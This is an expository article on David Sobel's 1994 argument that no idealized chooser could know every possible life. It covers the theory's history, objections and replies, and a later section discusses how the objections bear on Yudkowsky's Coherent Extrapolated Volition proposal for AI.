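# David Sobel's 1994 critique of full-information accounts of well-being

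## What full-information accounts say about a good life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that philosophers cannot define a person's good as whatever she would want if fully informed about her options. The definition requires an imagined version of the person who knows what each of her possible lives would be like, and Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all that knowledge. In the paper's abstract, he called the approach "unworkable".

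Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A doctor who dies young fighting an epidemic may have led a life that everybody admires but that went rather badly for her. A theory of well-being concerns how well her life went for her, while whether it was admirable is a question for moral theory.

Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because she desires them or has some other favouring attitude towards them. In a review of Sobel's book *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble quotes a list of such attitudes that includes liking, valuing, preferring and caring for. Unlike beliefs, these attitudes can't be true or false. Suppose that friendship is good for Ann and that she wants friends. An opponent of subjectivism can accept both statements, and can even accept that people always want what is good for them, but holds that Ann's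 desire responds to a value that was there already. Sobel (2009) stressed in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that subjectivists therefore have to claim more than a perfect match between desires and goods. They have to claim that friendship is good for Ann because she desires it.

Full-information accounts are attractive partly because they tie a person's good to what she herself would want. The philosopher Peter Railton, who gave the account one of its best-known forms in the 1980s, wanted a conception of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating" to her. It would be strange to insist that opera is good for someone who would never warm to it, however well she came to know it.

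### Why actual desires are a poor guide

The simplest form of subjectivism makes a person's good depend on what she actually wants. Two cases from Sobel's 2009 article show that what a person wants can differ from what is good for her. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying, and so bad for her. In the second, someone has never tried pineapple and has no wish to, but eating some would benefit him because he would love the taste.

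The bride wanted to marry him and she did, so her desire was satisfied even though she ended up unhappy. In the standard usage, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, whatever the person then feels.

Some mistaken desires are easy to handle because the mistake concerns only the means. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin. Once he learns this, he still wants a gin and tonic but no longer reaches for that bottle. One could try to treat the pineapple example the same way, by saying that the man wanted tasty food all along and lacked a fact about where to find it. The theorists Sobel criticised gave information a larger role. They held that learning what something is like may change what a person wants for its own sake, and that the new desire then has authority over the old one.

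In a full-information account, the theorist starts with the actual person and imagines her with complete information, both about the world and about what each option would be like as part of her life. The preferences of this idealized chooser determine what is good for the actual person. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the requirement as full comprehension, "both intellectually and imaginatively", of her situation and of the ways her life might go. In the reviewed article, Connie Rosati calls the idealized chooser the "Ideal Advisor".

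Full-information accounts give the right answer in both awkward cases. The informed woman knows what the marriage would be like and no longer wants it, while the informed man wants the pineapple. The accounts do this without a list of things that are good for people regardless of their attitudes. The idealized chooser begins with the person's own likes and dislikes, so two people given the same information may still want different lives, and different lives will then be good for them. Sobel argued in 2009 that subjectivists are entitled to consult desires that nobody actually has, because only an informed desire is for its object as that object really is.

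Most full-information accounts count only some of a person's informed preferences towards her well-being. A mother who knows all the facts may prefer the future in which she gives up her health for her child's. If every informed preference counted, that future would be the best one for her, and she would have sacrificed nothing. Sobel acknowledged that it has proved difficult to say which preferences should count.

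### From Mill to Brandt

Sobel traced full-information accounts back to John Stuart Mill. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with the sensation of pleasure. Mill relied instead on competent judges, and in *Utilitarianism* he compared kinds of pleasure by the verdict of people who had tried both. Sobel drew a more general principle from this test, with the person herself as judge. If she is fully acquainted with both x and y, and prefers x for its own sake and apart from moral considerations, then x does more for her well-being than y, whatever other properties the two have.

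The last clause makes this a subjectivist test, because it lets no fact about x, such as how pleasant or noble it is, overturn the preference. The acquaintance clause later caused problems. It is easy to meet when x and y are two puddings, or poetry and a parlour game, since plenty of people know both. It is much harder to meet when x and y are whole lives, and harder still when the test has to cover every life a person could have led.

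In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick described what the judge would have to know. He considered identifying the good with the desirable, which could mean what a person would desire, though not necessarily what she ought to desire, if she thought it within her reach and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. The strength of her desire would match the degree of desirability. An intellectual forecast of parenthood might consist of facts about sleep, money and the divorce rate. Someone could learn all of them and still have little idea how it would feel to be a particular child's mother, so the emotional forecast matters just as much.

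The idea spread widely in the twentieth century. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls connected a person's good with the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) supplied the version that Sobel took as a starting point. In a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly confronts her desires with the relevant information, as vividly as possible, and the desires that survive count as rational. In the utilitarian theory built on this process, benefiting people means satisfying the desires they would have if fully informed. Sobel also lists John Harsanyi, Richard Hare, David Gauthier, James Griffin and Shelly Kagan among the philosophers who elaborated or endorsed accounts of this kind.

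These writers differed in how much information they required. Williams, who was writing about reasons for action, required only that the person be free of false beliefs. David Lewis, writing about value, required completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Sobel explains that a person can lack a great many truths and still have an accurate sense of what an option would be like for her to live. On that reading, "full information" is a slightly misleading name. The idealized chooser needs to know what her possible lives are like, but she doesn't need facts that make no difference to them, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach. The weaker formulations make it no easier for her to know what those lives are like.

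### Railton's formula

Suppose a woman wants to see a film this evening but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for her. Her fully informed counterpart already knows the time, so has no desire to look it up. If something is good for a person only when her fully informed counterpart wants it, then looking up the time is not good for this woman.

The trouble comes from the very thing that was supposed to help. Information makes the idealized chooser a better judge, but it also gives her different needs, and some of what she wants will suit only someone in her position. Railton's solution was to ask her about the actual woman's position. Call the actual person A and her fully informed counterpart A+. The two versions are then:

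- Simple version: x is good for A if and only if A+ would want x.
- Railton's version: x is good for A if and only if A+, contemplating A's situation, would want A to want x.

The second version contains two wants: A+, who has full knowledge, wants A to want something. A still doesn't know the film times, so A+ can want her to want to look them up, and the example is no longer a problem. The idealized chooser has become an adviser to someone who knows far less than she does. Railton added that A+ must be vividly informed about A herself as well as A's circumstances, and must make no errors of reasoning, including errors about the means to her ends.

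The inner want also causes difficulties. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, distinguished four ways of reading the formula and rejected the first three. A+ cannot sensibly want A to have a desire that would be irrational for A, and whether a desire would be rational for A depends on a particular route by which A could come to it. Shemmer concluded that A+ can reasonably want A to want only what fits the information A+ could reliably convey to her. This worry differs from Sobel's because it concerns how knowledge could pass from A+ to A, and it would remain even if A+ could acquire that knowledge without difficulty.

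Railton asks what the idealized chooser would advise rather than what she would want. This makes little difference to Sobel's critique, because an adviser needs to know just as much about what each life is like to recommend one over another.

### The first step of consequentialism

Sobel began the 1994 article with moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts or policies by how good their results are. On what he called the standard consequentialist position, they first measure how good each life is for the person living it, then combine the measures in some morally acceptable way.

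A small example shows how the steps differ. If one policy would leave Ann with a life worth 10 and Bob with a life worth 2, and another would leave them with 6 and 5, anyone who simply adds the values will choose the first, by 12 to 11. Someone who cares about equality, or who gives extra weight to the worse off, will probably choose the second. Philosophers have argued about this choice at length, but they take for granted the four numbers, which come from the first step.

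Sobel was puzzled that the second step, combining people's well-being, had received "the lion's share" of the criticism. He thought the first step, measuring each person's well-being, was at least as doubtful, and he saw no comparable body of debate about it. If the first step fails, there is nothing to combine, which is as much a problem for those who favor equality as for those who favor the largest total. The full-information account was a leading candidate for measuring well-being, so a flaw in it would matter even to people with no special interest in the theory of desire.

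The argument would not damage a hedonism that measures lives by the pleasure in them, since it needs no idealized chooser, though it has other problems. Consequentialists also don't have to promote well-being. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, observed that they have typically told us to promote it, and that the plausibility of this answer depends on what well-being is. Bramble reports that Sobel preferred to promote what a person informedly wants others to promote for her sake, whether or not it adds to her well-being. That proposal still relies on informed wants, so it does not obviously escape the 1994 argument.

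The article appeared in the journal *Ethics* in July 1994. Sobel reprinted it, with a new postscript, as the second chapter of *From Valuing to Value: A Defense of Subjectivism* (2017). Bramble, who is not a subjectivist, considers it the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years and remarks that it is odd to find it in a book defending that view.

Sobel's article belongs with those by David Velleman (1988), Connie Rosati (1995) and Don Loeb (1995), none of whom, as Sobel later put it, could see how anyone might have a perfect forecast of every option in a person's life. A more common objection to full-information accounts had been that we could never find out what such an idealized person would want. A defender can accept this, because some facts about our good may be hard for us to discover. But if such a person is impossible even in principle, there are no preferences to discover,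 and the account fails to specify what our good is.

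## Why no single chooser could know every life from the inside

Sobel doubted that an idealized chooser could exist because living one life changes what it is like to live the next. Bramble quotes Sobel's doubts about combining every possible life in "a single consciousness".

The argument has six steps:

1. The idealized chooser's preferences settle what is good for a person only if the chooser has an accurate grasp of what each of that person's possible lives would be like.
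2. For some lives, only first-hand knowledge gives her that grasp, so she has to live them.
3. While living each life, she either remembers the lives she has already lived or does not.
4. If she remembers them, some of the later lives will not be the lives that the person herself would have led.
5. If she does not remember them, she has to recover the memories before choosing, and what she recovers may differ from what the lives were like.
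6. So no single chooser has the knowledge that the account requires.

The conclusion is stronger than the steps leading up to it, which are qualified with "some" and "may." Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) give a reason why a few failures could be enough. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, they consider whether Sobel's objections also threaten a proposal in machine ethics. They point out that a definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method of estimating her good can survive some errors. A reader's comment on the article objected that a definition should be no more precise than the thing it defines. A theory of heaps of sand that gave a yes or no for every pile would be suspicious, and perhaps some pairs of lives have no exact ranking either. That seems right about lives that are nearly equally good. The objection helps less if the lives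 the chooser cannot grasp are the ones most unlike the person's present life, because then the account gives no answer about her largest choices.

### Is a description enough?

Suppose the chooser lives none of the lives and instead reads a long, accurate description of each. Philosophers often use Frank Jackson's story of Mary to consider whether description can replace experience. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. David Lewis thought that she gains the ability to recognize and imagine red, but no new fact. Sobel's premise is compatible both with Lewis's view and with the view that she learns a new fact, because it requires only that the chooser can't get what she lacks by reading.

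A description of a whole life may leave out Sidgwick's emotional forecast. A reader may learn that most monks find the silence hard for a year and then come to need it, but she still has to guess how far that would make up for not having children.

Anton Tupa rejected the premise in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being*. He thought a judge could assess a life flawlessly using propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case), without taking the point of view of the person living it. He found it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be "evaluative in any important sense".

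For some preferences he is clearly right. A woman who wants a faithful husband can learn from a description whether a given life contains one, whereas she might be deceived if she lived it. Descriptions can also report feelings. If a man who has never tried pineapple hears from a reliable source that he would love it, he knows enough to order some. But that report conveys the verdict he would reach by tasting, and with whole lives there may be no such verdict. A woman could learn from a description that she would love both monastic life and motherhood and still not know which she would prefer, because in neither life would she have lived the other.

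Another worry about the premise is that living a life can make someone a worse judge of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose proposal Muehlhauser and Williamson were examining, commented that if he were addicted to heroin he would think it a great idea, but that he didn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. Craving is part of what there is to know about an addict's life, so a chooser who has lived that life may still have the craving afterward. The example doesn't show, however, that a book could teach someone what addiction is like.

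In *Transformative Experience*, a book about major life decisions, the philosopher L. A. Paul later gave the premise some support. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and also changes what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child. If Paul is right, a woman can't work out from other parents' reports how much she herself would value being a parent. Her past experience is some help, as it is when someone who likes mango guesses that he will like pineapple, but a guess is much weaker when the new experience will also change the guesser's tastes.

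### One life after another

If the chooser has to live the lives, the obvious arrangement is the serial version, in which she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones throughout. She gains a great deal of first-hand knowledge this way, but her memories can change what a later life is like, so some of what she learns is about lives different from the ones she is supposed to compare.

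Sobel's example is a first kiss. The person whose good is in question would not yet know what kissing someone is like. A chooser on her fortieth life might remember thirty-nine earlier first kisses. She may enjoy this one, but she can't be nervous or astonished in the way the person would be, and those feelings are much of what makes it a first kiss. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives a similar example from public life. If all of someone's possible lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will have its genuine effect on the chooser only once.

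Changing the order of the lives would not help, since only one of them can come first. The difficulty also extends beyond first experiences, because many lives depend on not knowing how the alternatives would have turned out. A young doctor may spend years wondering whether she should have been a musician. The serial chooser has already lived as the musician, so she can experience the doctor's working days but not the doctor's doubts. She might even resign from the hospital, and then she would no longer be living the doctor's life.

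### A chooser without a character

Rosati reached a similar conclusion by thinking about character instead of memory. As Norlin explains her argument, the life a person chooses shapes her tastes, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not. Suppose a woman could spend her life either attending sympathetically to other people or being resolutely obtuse. Her choice would also decide which sensibilities she develops and which she stifles. But a normal person must already have a certain character to appreciate either life fully. An obtuse woman can list her friends' faults without feeling the discomfort she causes them. A sympathetic woman would feel it, so she cannot know the ease of not noticing.

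A chooser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change her character to suit each one. Rosati concluded that the chooser would then have no independent personality on which to base a preference. This problem is different from Sobel's and in one way deeper, because even a chooser who knew every life perfectly would need some cares of her own to prefer one.

Norlin was not convinced that Rosati had shown such a chooser to be impossible, rather than just showing that attempts to imagine her lead to "vexing problems". Ordinary people offer some support for this doubt. A man who was callous at eighteen and is considerate at forty may remember very well how pleasant it was not to care, and still prefer being considerate. But he prefers it as a considerate man, and his eighteen-year-old self would have chosen differently between the same two lives. So a chooser can probably know something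 of both characters and keep a standpoint, as long as the standpoint belongs to one of them. Rosati's chooser, however, was supposed to compare the lives from an independent position, which the considerate man does not have.

One solution, which Norlin thought Rosati might accept, is to require only that the chooser know everything she is capable of knowing about her options. Such a person could exist, but she would know least about the lives furthest from her own character, so there would be less reason to let her preferences about those lives determine what is good for her.

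In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defended the account against Rosati by arguing that becoming fully informed would change a person in beneficial ways. This bears on whether she should defer to the person she would become. But if "beneficial" means good for her, the account has to appeal to an informed chooser to show the benefit, and Rosati had questioned whether there could be one. If it means only that the changes make her a better judge, she still needs a character from which to judge.

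### Forgetting and remembering

The amnesia version repairs the serial version by removing the memories that caused the trouble. It has four stages:

1. Block the chooser's memories of everything outside the life she is about to lead.
2. Have her live that life as the person herself would live it.
3. Block her memory of it and start her on the next life, repeating this until she has lived them all.
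4. Restore all the memories and ask which life she prefers.

With her memory of other lives blocked, the chooser can experience each first kiss as her first and feel the doctor's doubts again. This works rather like the precautions in a careful test of ice cream flavours, which Sobel described in 2009. The testers might have people cleanse their palates between samples so that toothpaste or the previous flavour doesn't spoil the next one. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Sobel considered the amnesia version the most plausible way for a chooser to gain the experience she needs.

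Sobel objects to the last stage, when the chooser wakes with her memories of all the lives. Living a life from one outlook may be very unlike suddenly recalling it from a vastly different one. Her outlook now draws on all the lives together, so she did not have it in any of them. She may therefore be unable to assess properly what she went through when she knew of only one life.

Imagine that one of the lives was devout. While she lived it, she was certain that God heard her prayers, and the certainty ran through everything she did. She now recalls it along with several hundred lives in which she believed nothing of the kind or believed something incompatible. She can remember that she was certain, much as an adult remembers being afraid of the dark. If the certainty itself doesn't return, she has lost part of what the life was like. If it does return, so do the convictions of the other lives,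 and she has to choose while holding all of them at once. (Sobel also wondered whether the process would drive her insane, which is a separate question.)

A defender can answer that the chooser is idealized and may have as good a memory as the theory needs. This removes ordinary forgetting, but it is harder to see how it removes Sobel's problem, which would arise even if she could recall every hour. She has changed since living the life, and a more detailed memory does not undo that change. Still, Sobel claims only that recalling a life may differ greatly from living it. The difference could be small for lives close to her outlook when she remembers them, so the objection is strongest against comparisons between lives with very different values or beliefs.

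### Campbell's repeat visits

Campbell developed a version of the amnesia procedure that makes the last stage much less abrupt. The chooser enters a life as if it were a dream. While it lasts, she takes it for reality and has no memory of being anyone else. When she wakes, she vividly recalls that life, her earlier "dreams" and the waking periods between them, and she can tell them apart. She can return to any life as often as she likes. Campbell also gave her an idealized memory, so she recalls how each moment felt at the time, regardless of how she came to see it later in that life.

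This chooser never has to take in all the lives at once, because she can visit one, wake, visit another, wake again and compare the two, returning to either if she is unsure. Don Loeb had objected that repeated experience could leave a chooser bored or bitter. Campbell replied that amnesia makes every visit the same as the first, like seeing a film again with no memory of having seen it.

Repeat visits keep the memories fresh, but the same waking person compares the lives each time. Campbell considered a chooser who is obtuse whenever she is awake. However completely she enters into a sympathetic life, she has to judge it after waking up obtuse. He suggested that so many visits to other points of view would gradually make her less obtuse, and that returning to the lives would correct distortions of memory, since these take time to develop. The suggestion about obtuseness is plausible, but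 it means that the visits change her character, which again raises Rosati's question about what standpoint remains.

He also conceded that no one could fully appreciate a sadist's life and a philanthropist's at the same moment. He did not think this mattered, because nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once either, and people compare them easily. The reply shows that simultaneous appreciation is too much to ask. The analogy is weaker as a reply to Rosati's point, because someone who tastes chocolate and then strawberry has the same palate for both, while the sadist and the philanthropist differ in what they enjoy.

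To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Campbell gave a life two points for each comparison it wins, one for a tie and none for a loss. He needed a rule of this kind because ties can be misleading. Suppose the chooser can't tell X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is better than Z:

| Life | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
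| Z | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

Campbell took a tie to mean that two lives are too close for the chooser to tell apart. A tie can't mean that they are exactly equal, because X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X does not equal Z. On Campbell's reading, the totals put X above Y and Y above Z, even though the chooser could not detect either difference directly.

The rule works well if each life has a real place on a single scale. If X, Y and Z have true values of 10, 9 and 8, and the chooser notices only differences of 2 or more, she will produce exactly the results in the table. More generally, if the smallest difference she can notice is always the same, a better life will never score below a worse one, because it beats every life the worse one beats and loses only to lives that also beat the worse one.

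Preferences need not reflect such a scale. If a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each life wins once and loses once, and each scores 2. The rule then produces a three-way tie, even though she had a preference in every pair.

Campbell could assume a scale because he was ranking lives by satisfaction, meaning how good or bad a person feels on the whole. The chooser reports which life felt better, and her preference does not count. He made this change because a life as a serial killer might turn out to be the most satisfying one open to a person, and most people, once informed, would hopefully still not want it.

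He also described two lives that are identical until the final year, when a woman either stays happily unaware of her husband's affairs or finds out about them. A chooser who has visited both lives knows that the woman in the first is deceived, and may prefer the second for that reason. But Campbell asks only which life felt better, so this knowledge doesn't change the answer.

The change removes most of Rosati's difficulty. The chooser needs no cares of her own to report which of two experiences felt better, and Campbell remarked that even a lab rat might do this by pressing levers. The change also makes Sobel's recall objection easier to handle. The waking chooser can be right or wrong about how satisfying a life was, because that is a fact about the life. Campbell said that the ranking would exist even without her, so her job is only to discover it. He could then reasonably accept a procedure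 that is imperfect but far more reliable than everyday comparisons.

A full-information theorist can't use this answer so easily. On that theory, the chooser's preference is supposed to make one life better for the person than another, so there is no separate ranking to check a preference formed from a distorted memory against. Campbell allowed that the demand for a standpoint applies more naturally to judgments that determine value than to judgments of satisfaction. He offered his model as an account of "phenomenal well-being", or how well a life goes from the inside, and left open what else might matter to well-being as a whole. If it matters to the deceived wife that her marriage is not a sham, the theorist has to ask the waking chooser which life she wants, and her answer will depend on what she cares about when awake.

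## Whether informed choosers would agree, stay sane and judge fairly

Even if someone could know all of a woman's possible lives from the inside, there might be no single verdict about which is best for her. Her outlook changes as she gets older, and even with full information she could prefer a different life under each outlook.

### Too many voices

Suppose that Ann longs to go to sea at twenty-two, and that at sixty she cares most about having her family nearby. A theorist imagining a fully informed Ann could start from Ann at either age or on any day in between. As Muehlhauser and Williamson present Sobel's objection, Ann therefore has many idealized choosers, who may disagree and form a "discordant chorus".

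Information would settle some of the disagreement. If the younger Ann undervalues family life only because she doesn't know what it is like, she will value it more once she knows. But a man of sixty may remember exactly how thrilling it was to ride a motorcycle and still disagree with his younger self about how much riding matters, because he now cares less about thrills.

The theorist could let one self decide for all of them. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this looks ad hoc. People usually trust an older self because she knows more, but full information gives the younger Ann the same knowledge. Ann's present self has a better claim to decide what to do today, since she is the one who has to act. But it would be odd to measure Ann's whole life by her present preferences, as its value for her could then rise or fall merely because she had grown older.

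Another possibility is to combine the verdicts. Imagine that each informed self scores two lives:

| | Life at sea | Life at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Ann at 60 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |
| Total with the older Ann's scores doubled | 16 | 20 |

Scores like these record the order of a person's preferences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but they have no common unit. If all of the older Ann's scores are doubled, they still describe the same preferences, but the result is reversed. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, arising here within a single life.

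It is also unclear whose scores to include, since a person would be a different sixty-year-old after a life at sea than after a life at home. If the theorist consults only the selves who belong to a given life, each life will be judged by a different group. He could instead consult all the possible selves, but most of them will never exist.

All this would be unnecessary if the informed selves agreed. Muehlhauser and Williamson think that unlikely, and say that anyone who claims it should argue for it. Campbell hoped that informed choosers would converge, but noted that Railton's theory allows them to differ. His example was an addict whom circumstances force to give up his addiction. Campbell thought the change might make the addict better off even if full information would never convince him that it had. Agreement doesn't follow from the definition of an informed chooser, so a theorist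 who relies on agreement needs evidence about how people's preferences respond to information.

David Velleman's 1988 article on Brandt raised a related problem, which would arise even if Ann's outlook never changed. There are many ways to make a person all-knowing, and they may leave her with different desires. Ann might learn about a surgeon's life by starting with the patients who recovered or with the ones who died. She would end up knowing the same facts, but those she learned first might affect how she took in the rest. Giving the present Ann the final say doesn't help, because she has many possible informed versions. The theorist could specify one method of informing her, but that method would partly determine what is good for her, and he would need a reason for choosing it that did not already assume what is good for her.

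### Whether the chooser would stay sane

Sobel suggested that the amnesia version might drive the chooser insane, since by the end she would remember even the most dreadful lives the person could lead. An insane chooser could hardly advise anyone, and Railton's formula would exclude her anyway, since it requires her to make no errors of reasoning.

The theory already gives the chooser perfect information and rationality, but also requiring perfect sanity might leave it with no chooser. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that anyone similar enough to the person to set the standard for her good might go mad.

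How serious this is depends on what would keep her sane. A larger memory seems harmless, because it needn't alter what she likes or dislikes. But she might instead stay sane because nothing horrifies her any more. Some of the lives contain torture or the death of a child, and the actual woman's horror at such things is a large part of why those lives would be bad for her. A chooser who didn't feel it might rank those lives much too high. The theorist needs a chooser who feels the horror fully during the life and can bear to remember it afterward. Nobody has had to recover from hundreds of lives, but some people recover from terrible experiences with their values more or less intact, so such a chooser isn't obviously impossible.

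A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article dismisses the worry as anthropomorphism. On this view, Sobel treats an idealization as if it were a real person. Physicists reason about frictionless planes without asking how anyone would make them, and philosophers could likewise reason about a perfect chooser without asking how she would cope.

The comparison works for ordinary limits such as tiredness or lack of time. It is less convincing for the chooser's emotions, because her preferences depend on them. Her preferences have authority over Ann's good because she is a version of Ann, and a flawless calculator with no feelings of its own would lack that authority. It could perhaps predict what a fully informed Ann would want, but only if there were something she would want.

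### Better off dead

A chooser who stayed sane might still judge ordinary lives unfairly. Having known far better lives, she may see Ann's life as someone might see her own life after an accident left her with severe brain damage. She might conclude that Ann would be better off dead.

Sobel allowed that this advice might sometimes be right, since death may sometimes be good for a person. But he worried that the chooser would judge Ann's life by how far it falls short of the best lives instead of by what it contains. Suppose a life only just worth living scores 0, Ann's life scores 40 and the best life the chooser has known scores 100. Ann's life is then 40 points better than death, but the chooser may notice only that it is 60 points worse than the best life she remembers.

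In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky connected this with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate gains and losses relative to their current position. Losses typically hurt about two to two and a half times as much as equal gains please, so the fall from 100 to 40 would feel like a loss of well over 100. He added that experimenters can exploit such judgments to make people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent chooser must therefore judge outcomes instead of gains and losses, which should remove the bias against Ann's life. Yudkowsky would also give the chooser an accurate model of the original person, so that it could recognize how much joy a modest improvement would bring her.

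This is a good answer if the chooser's contempt comes only from her point of comparison, but it might also come from new values. Suppose the best lives taught her to care above all about a kind of mathematics that Ann could never follow. She could then judge Ann's life by what it contains and still find little of value in it. A full-information theorist can't easily call this a bias, because the theory allows information to change what a person wants for its own sake.

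Another commenter thought that a chooser so greatly improved would advise raising Ann to the same level, not killing her, because the process that improved the chooser could be repeated on Ann. That might be sound advice for an AI that could carry it out. But it leaves open whether Ann's life is worth living as it stands, which a theory of well-being must also answer.

### A parliament of simulated selves

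Muehlhauser and Williamson were testing a plan for AI against these objections. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had set out an objective for an AI much more capable than people. According to Arbital's online reference entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, such an AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings.

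Yudkowsky's comments explain how the method might work for one person. An AI observes a man and learns to predict that he will drink from a glass that he believes contains water but that contains bleach. If the AI can separate what the man values from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own more accurate ones and work out that he would ask for a different glass.

Muehlhauser and Williamson thought that finding out what humanity would want might require finding out, at least roughly, what each individual would want. The step for individuals looks very much like a full-information account, except that it only has to estimate a person's good, and an estimate, like an opinion poll, can be useful even when it is slightly wrong.

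The procedure they considered borrows the idea of a parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

1. Simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths.
2. Appoint some of these versions to a parliament.
3. Let them vote on the choices to be made and trade with one another.

Trading lets members show how much they care about each issue. The younger Ann might give up her say about where to retire in return for ten years at sea, and nobody would have to measure her preferences and the older Ann's in the same unit. Muehlhauser and Williamson concluded that the parliament avoids the problem of too many voices because it provides a way to combine them. They also thought it escapes the objections about recall and madness, since no member has to live through one life after another and then remember them.

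Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledged two remaining problems. A member who has known a magnificent life may still look down on ordinary ones, so the better-off-dead objection "plausibly retains its initial force". And each member has experienced only some of the person's possible lives. If certain lives can't be judged without first-hand knowledge, no member can compare her own life with all the others, and she may value parts of it too much or too little. They said this might be fatal to a definition of personal value, but thought that its importance for an AI depends on whether the members together know enough to produce a good outcome.

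Muehlhauser and Williamson warned that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing the members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". They also worried that the programmers might have moral obligations to accurate simulations.

One commenter asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when nobody accepts it as a final answer to disagreements between people. The difficulty is that the outcome depends on how the seats are divided. Six young Anns and four old ones will probably send her to sea, while four young and six old will probably keep her at home. Trading votes reduces this effect, but the larger group still has more votes to trade. Spreading the seats evenly across her life may be reasonable enough for estimating Ann's good, but using that spread to define her good would need a justification, much as letting one self rule would.

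Yudkowsky was not worried by the number of selves, because he thought there could not be too many voices, only "the number of voices you can manage to model on available hardware". Adding voices makes sense in a poll, where a larger sample usually gives a better estimate. But Sobel asked what the poll would be estimating. If Ann's good is nothing more than what the voices say, and they conflict, hearing more of them won't help determine what is good for her.

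Yudkowsky thought some voices should count for less, such as that of the heroin addict he imagined becoming. He wanted the procedure to evaluate possible futures by a person's current values, including her current views about satisfying desires she might acquire later. It would include the addict's craving among the facts without counting it as a reason to supply heroin. This handles the addict well, but it could undervalue a change for the better. A woman who does not currently want children might give little weight to the love she would feel for her child. Yudkowsky admitted that designing such a procedure would still involve much of the difficulty Sobel had raised.

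### Lives that have no ranking

A full-information theorist may not need Ann's informed selves to agree. He could say that one life is better for her than another when all of them prefer it, and that neither is better when they disagree. Suppose they all prefer both a life at sea and a life at home to a life of addiction, but disagree about which of those two is better. On this view, addiction is worse for Ann than either, and the sea and home are incomparable, so the theory is right not to rank them.

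Incomparable lives differ from equally good ones. If the two lives were equally good, slightly better pay at sea would make the seafaring life better. But a small rise in pay wouldn't change the older Ann's preference, so the lives would remain unranked. The same rule can deal with Velleman's point. If different ways of informing Ann lead to different preferences between two lives, perhaps there is no fact about which is better for her.

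The reply is plausible, but it makes things harder for consequentialists. They need a number for each life before they can combine Ann's well-being with Bob's, and a ranking with gaps can't always provide one.

A rule of unanimity could also leave many pairs of lives unranked, because Ann has a great many possible selves and a single dissenter is enough to prevent a ranking. Requiring only a large majority brings back circular rankings. With ten lives and ten selves, nine selves can prefer the first life to the second, nine can prefer the second to the third, and so on to the tenth, which nine can prefer to the first. Unanimity avoids such circles, but the chooser who despises ordinary lives remains a problem. If she alone would rather Ann were dead, the rule implies that Ann's contented life is no better for Ann than death.

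## How Sobel later defended informed desires

Sobel remained sympathetic to subjectivism after 1994. In a footnote to his 1998 article on well-being and morality, he still saw "real difficulties" in specifying how well informed a person must be before her preferences determine her good. He cited his own critique and Rosati's, then assumed for the rest of the article that some suitable standpoint existed. By 2009, Sobel considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being, though he granted that serious criticisms remained unanswered.

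Sobel's main reason for favouring subjectivism comes from matters of taste. One person has a reason to order chocolate ice cream and another to order vanilla, and usually the only explanation is that they like different flavours. Bramble reports that Sobel called such cases "the thin end of the wedge". If what people like determines what is good for them here, it would be odd if it counted for nothing elsewhere. Bramble thinks chocolate is good for those who like it because it gives them pleasure, which he takes to be a particular kind of feeling. Sobel holds that a feeling is a pleasure only if the person wants it, so desire still explains the benefit.

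### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to consult informed desires. Sobel quotes Enoch's example of a watch. A man who wants to know the time has a reason to check his watch's battery, because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could not make the watch wrong, and there would be no reason to replace the battery.

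Enoch thought that subjectivists were in this second situation. If Ann's desires make things good for her, they can't be mistaken about what is good for her, so it is unclear what information would improve. If information does improve them, that suggests they were tracking a good that was already there. A subjectivist could go back to actual desires, but would then have to say that the doomed marriage is good for the bride. Enoch also thought it wasn't enough for informed desires to give the right answers, since a theorist could rig many procedures to do that.

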